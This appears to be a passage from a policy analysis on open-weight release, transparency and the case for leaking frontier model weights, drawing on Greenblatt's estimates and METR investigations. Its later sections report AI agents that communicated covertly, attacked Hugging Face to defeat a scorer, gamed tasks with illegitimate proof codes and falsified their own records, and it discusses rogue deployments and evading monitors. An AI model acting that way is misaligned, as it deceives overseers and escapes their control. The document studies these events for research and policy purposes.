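A recent debate about concentrated control of AI concerned planned releases. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The next day, companies including Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights.

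Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, argues that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models is itself a risk. This weakens competition and means that one failure can affect everyone, and outsiders might not detect it. If anyone can download a model, more people can look for its faults, and customers don't depend on one supplier. The letter also admits that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

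Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had made a more political version of the argument earlier that month. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues that a company controlling access to the frontier can begin to think of itself as the technology's governor. Konwinski grants that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". An insider who distrusts even well-meaning executives would agree with him.

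Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also signed, and they are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. They would keep that advantage no matter how many people could download a model. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but their position shows that open weights can spread access to models without changing who controls the computing power.

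Anthropic, the most prominent company that didn't sign, also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by the company, that it had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

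The signatories thought broad access would improve safety by helping defenders, but Amodei considered it at least as likely to help attackers. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

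His main fear about concentrated power was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, whatever other developers published. He therefore supported limits on chip sales and large-scale distillation. This reasonably addresses foreign governments, but he wrote much less about power inside American companies, the concern in the letter and in Forethought's work.

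### Public knowledge without public weights

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project takes a position between the two. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he says he used to oppose openness because he expected it to make companies race harder. He came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that he hadn't taken concentrated power seriously enough. He now wants the public to know what the best models can do and scientists to be able to study them, while "terrorists don't have access to the weights".

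He proposes that companies publish their best internal results on agreed tests and explain publicly why they think their models are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this drawback. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

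The idea had become more ambitious by July 2026. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". One option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make nearly all frontier AI research public, including algorithms and code, but treat the weights and much of the training data separately. The plan also calls for continued consumer access to the best models, on the grounds that people learn more from using a model than from reading about its test results. According to the plan, protecting weights will probably become necessary once AI matches top human experts.

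Publishing the algorithms and code would show rivals how to train a frontier model, so it could help them more than leaked weights, which leave the company's methods mostly secret. Training would still require enough chips to rule out nearly all criminals and terrorists, whereas a leak gives them a finished model. Publishing the research is therefore much better than leaking the weights for someone who wants a few more strong institutions to check a dominant company.

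Companies would strongly resist full research transparency. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, proposes a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect companies, ideally by working inside them. The author thinks auditing can achieve a great deal, but that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

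One reader of Kokotajlo's essay raised a more basic objection, that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI will hold the power, even if everyone knows about it. If a company went public and tried to let humanity decide, the reader expected the US government to take control of the process. Transparency would then warn people without giving them the means to act. This is a fair criticism of relying on openness alone, and it is why Forethought also wants legislators, boards and several companies to have real influence over decisions. Publishing the weights wouldn't give them that influence, because the company's leaders would still choose the next model's goals.

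## Would a leak help outside safety research?

People who study what goals a model has, and whether it hides them, can learn more from its weights than from its answers. With a hosted model, they see its text and sometimes a summary of its reasoning. With the weights, they can study the computation that produces the text, and change the model to see how its output changes.

### What researchers can do with weights

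Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A researcher might collect activations from answers known to be true and from answers the model had reason to know were false, then train a small program to tell the two apart. If the program works on new cases, it might detect deception that isn't visible in the text. The researcher can also alter the activations partway through and check whether the answer changes, which helps show whether they cause the behaviour.

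Researchers with the weights can also fine-tune the model without restriction, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can remove its refusal training to find out what it can do, or train in a hidden fault to see whether a safety test detects it. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, but restrict what customers can train them to do.

Experiments on downloaded weights are easier to repeat than experiments on a hosted model, which its developer can update or withdraw. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model mainly responsible, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

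Weights may be more useful to safety researchers than to people trying to build stronger models, because safety researchers often study the properties of a finished model. But a research group would have to pay $12,500 to $25,000 a week to run a model as large as the one in the test case, and more to retrain it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The strongest quantified case for open weights by someone worried about AI takeover is Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), which concerns models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt expects that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if nobody published them and hosted models had good safeguards.

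Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts COVID's death toll at 30 million and thinks publication would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or there would have to be some chance of a much worse pandemic. For example, a further 0.02% chance of one that killed 350 million people would add the remaining 70,000. Greenblatt expects rare, extreme events to make up much of the average, and thinks one well-publicised attack could inspire others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

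Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, so he would consider these releases harmful if they had no effect on greater dangers.

He thinks open releases do have such an effect, because they help outside safety research and make society more aware of AI. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. With a world population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would therefore offset its 100,000 deaths if it reduced the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. If the chance of takeover fell in proportion, it would go from 30% to about 29.998%.

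Someone with Greenblatt's views might therefore accept the harm. But nobody can measure such a small change, and if open release raised the chance of takeover by the same amount, it would double the expected deaths. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could help people outside AI companies advance general capabilities, which he thinks is probably bad. He thinks the net benefit is probably large enough but doesn't try to prove it.

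Greenblatt refuses to campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against them. He thinks a company that published such a model would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. An insider who leaks a model has even less authority to make that decision than the company does.

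Greenblatt also wants companies that publish such models to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses could reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. An insider can't do this for a model that has already been trained. The test-case leak brings public access forward by six months, so at his rate it would cause about 50,000 deaths on average if the leaked model were the first public one at this level. It would cause far fewer if people could already download a model at that level.

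### Have frontier models passed his limits?

Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can replicate and adapt on their own, or can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power.

The best evidence on the first limit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lorica notes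 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

These figures describe progress in the models as a whole, but Greenblatt's limit applies only to the part that comes from better algorithms. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them. The last column below assumes that algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress and that all of AI's contribution went into improving them. The table also applies METR's 80% to every row.

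| METR's estimate | Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Low end of the interval | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

On these assumptions, even the lowest row exceeds 1.5. METR's other analyses of the data gave results as low as 1.1, and the benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks. Still, Anthropic's best models have probably passed Greenblatt's first limit.

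Anthropic has come close to acknowledging an even larger speed-up. In the public version of an August report, it said AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic then wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold of twofold acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

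METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November, could fully automate AI research. The speed-up happened at a company with enormous computing power and its own research methods, so a university that downloaded the model wouldn't get the same effect, though rival developers might get much of it.

The evidence on replication is less clear. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The agents involved in July's hack went further. They communicated secretly for days and later broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.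 But they haven't shown that they could keep copies of themselves running outside the company, or pay for the computers, so they may not have passed the second limit.

A leak would make that limit easier to pass. An agent trying to replicate would no longer have to get its weights out of the developer's computers, because anyone could download them.

Greenblatt expects open release to be harmful once a model passes either of the two limits. By that test, leaking one of the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do more harm than good, even though he supports the general argument for open weights. He also considers a release harmful if it reveals important algorithmic advances that other leading developers don't know about, and an unreleased model is particularly likely to do that.

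### What researchers would do with a leaked model

One reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-sized weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and had mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, publishing good small models provides most of the research benefit, and developers can filter those more cheaply. Greenblatt expected large open models to become more useful as the software for studying them improved, but he saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. Another reply noted that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

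There is little newer evidence. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that R1 had made independent safety research on near-frontier models possible, and cited two examples. Those examples show that some researchers use large models, but not how many do. Cost is one reason to prefer small models, since a 32-billion-parameter model fits easily on one B300 GPU.

Researchers who want to study a very large model can already download Kimi K3, which is nearly the size of the model in the test case. They can develop a method for detecting deception on Kimi K3 and ask a closed developer to try it on its own model. A leak would let them study the model that worries the insider, which could matter a great deal if that model hides its reasoning in a way that open models don't.

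Many of the best-equipped researchers might refuse to use a leaked model. Universities and government institutes would have to consider the legal risks of working with stolen trade secrets, and companies that work with the developer could lose its cooperation. That risk would be especially serious for METR, which says its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies. Independent researchers might be more willing, but few of them could pay for the hardware. The 2023 LLaMA leak provides little evidence of what academic researchers would do with a stolen model, because they could already apply to Meta for the weights.

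Greenblatt writes that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. Companies already provide hosted access for other purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. A developer could similarly let safety researchers record activations and fine-tune a model on the developer's own machines.

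### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation of the July hack is a good example of what outsiders can learn without taking the weights. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who was working under contract, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their full written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

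About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

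The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. An outsider with only the weights could test whether the model would behave like this again, but couldn't discover what it had done in July.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI defined the dates it covered and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the main model. There was too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though some of the agents in the incident had been running on that model. METR reports that its AI analysts made errors that the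 team didn't notice for some time.

The Decoder describes the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Leaked weights would supply one important thing that METR lacked at OpenAI, but not the rest:

| Access needed | METR at OpenAI | Leaked weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Yes, for the leaked model |
| Complete records of the incident | Nearly complete | No |
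| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | No |
| Searches of the training data | No | No |
| Retraining with some data removed | No | No |

The missing records matter most for finding out whether a model has learned to deceive its monitors. In June, METR (2026) wrote that if later OpenAI models appeared to misbehave much less, they might just have become better at avoiding detection. It said that ruling this out "requires deep access to internal systems". Activations might give some clues, but investigators would also need to know what the monitoring caught during training and how the developer responded.

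Longer access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its assessment of AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. A critic could fairly say that a company that controls access can keep outsiders from learning what matters. Leaking the weights wouldn't solve this, because weights don't contain a company's internal measurements or its decisions about computing power. An insider who wants outsiders to find a particular problem can do more by telling authorised investigators which records to request.
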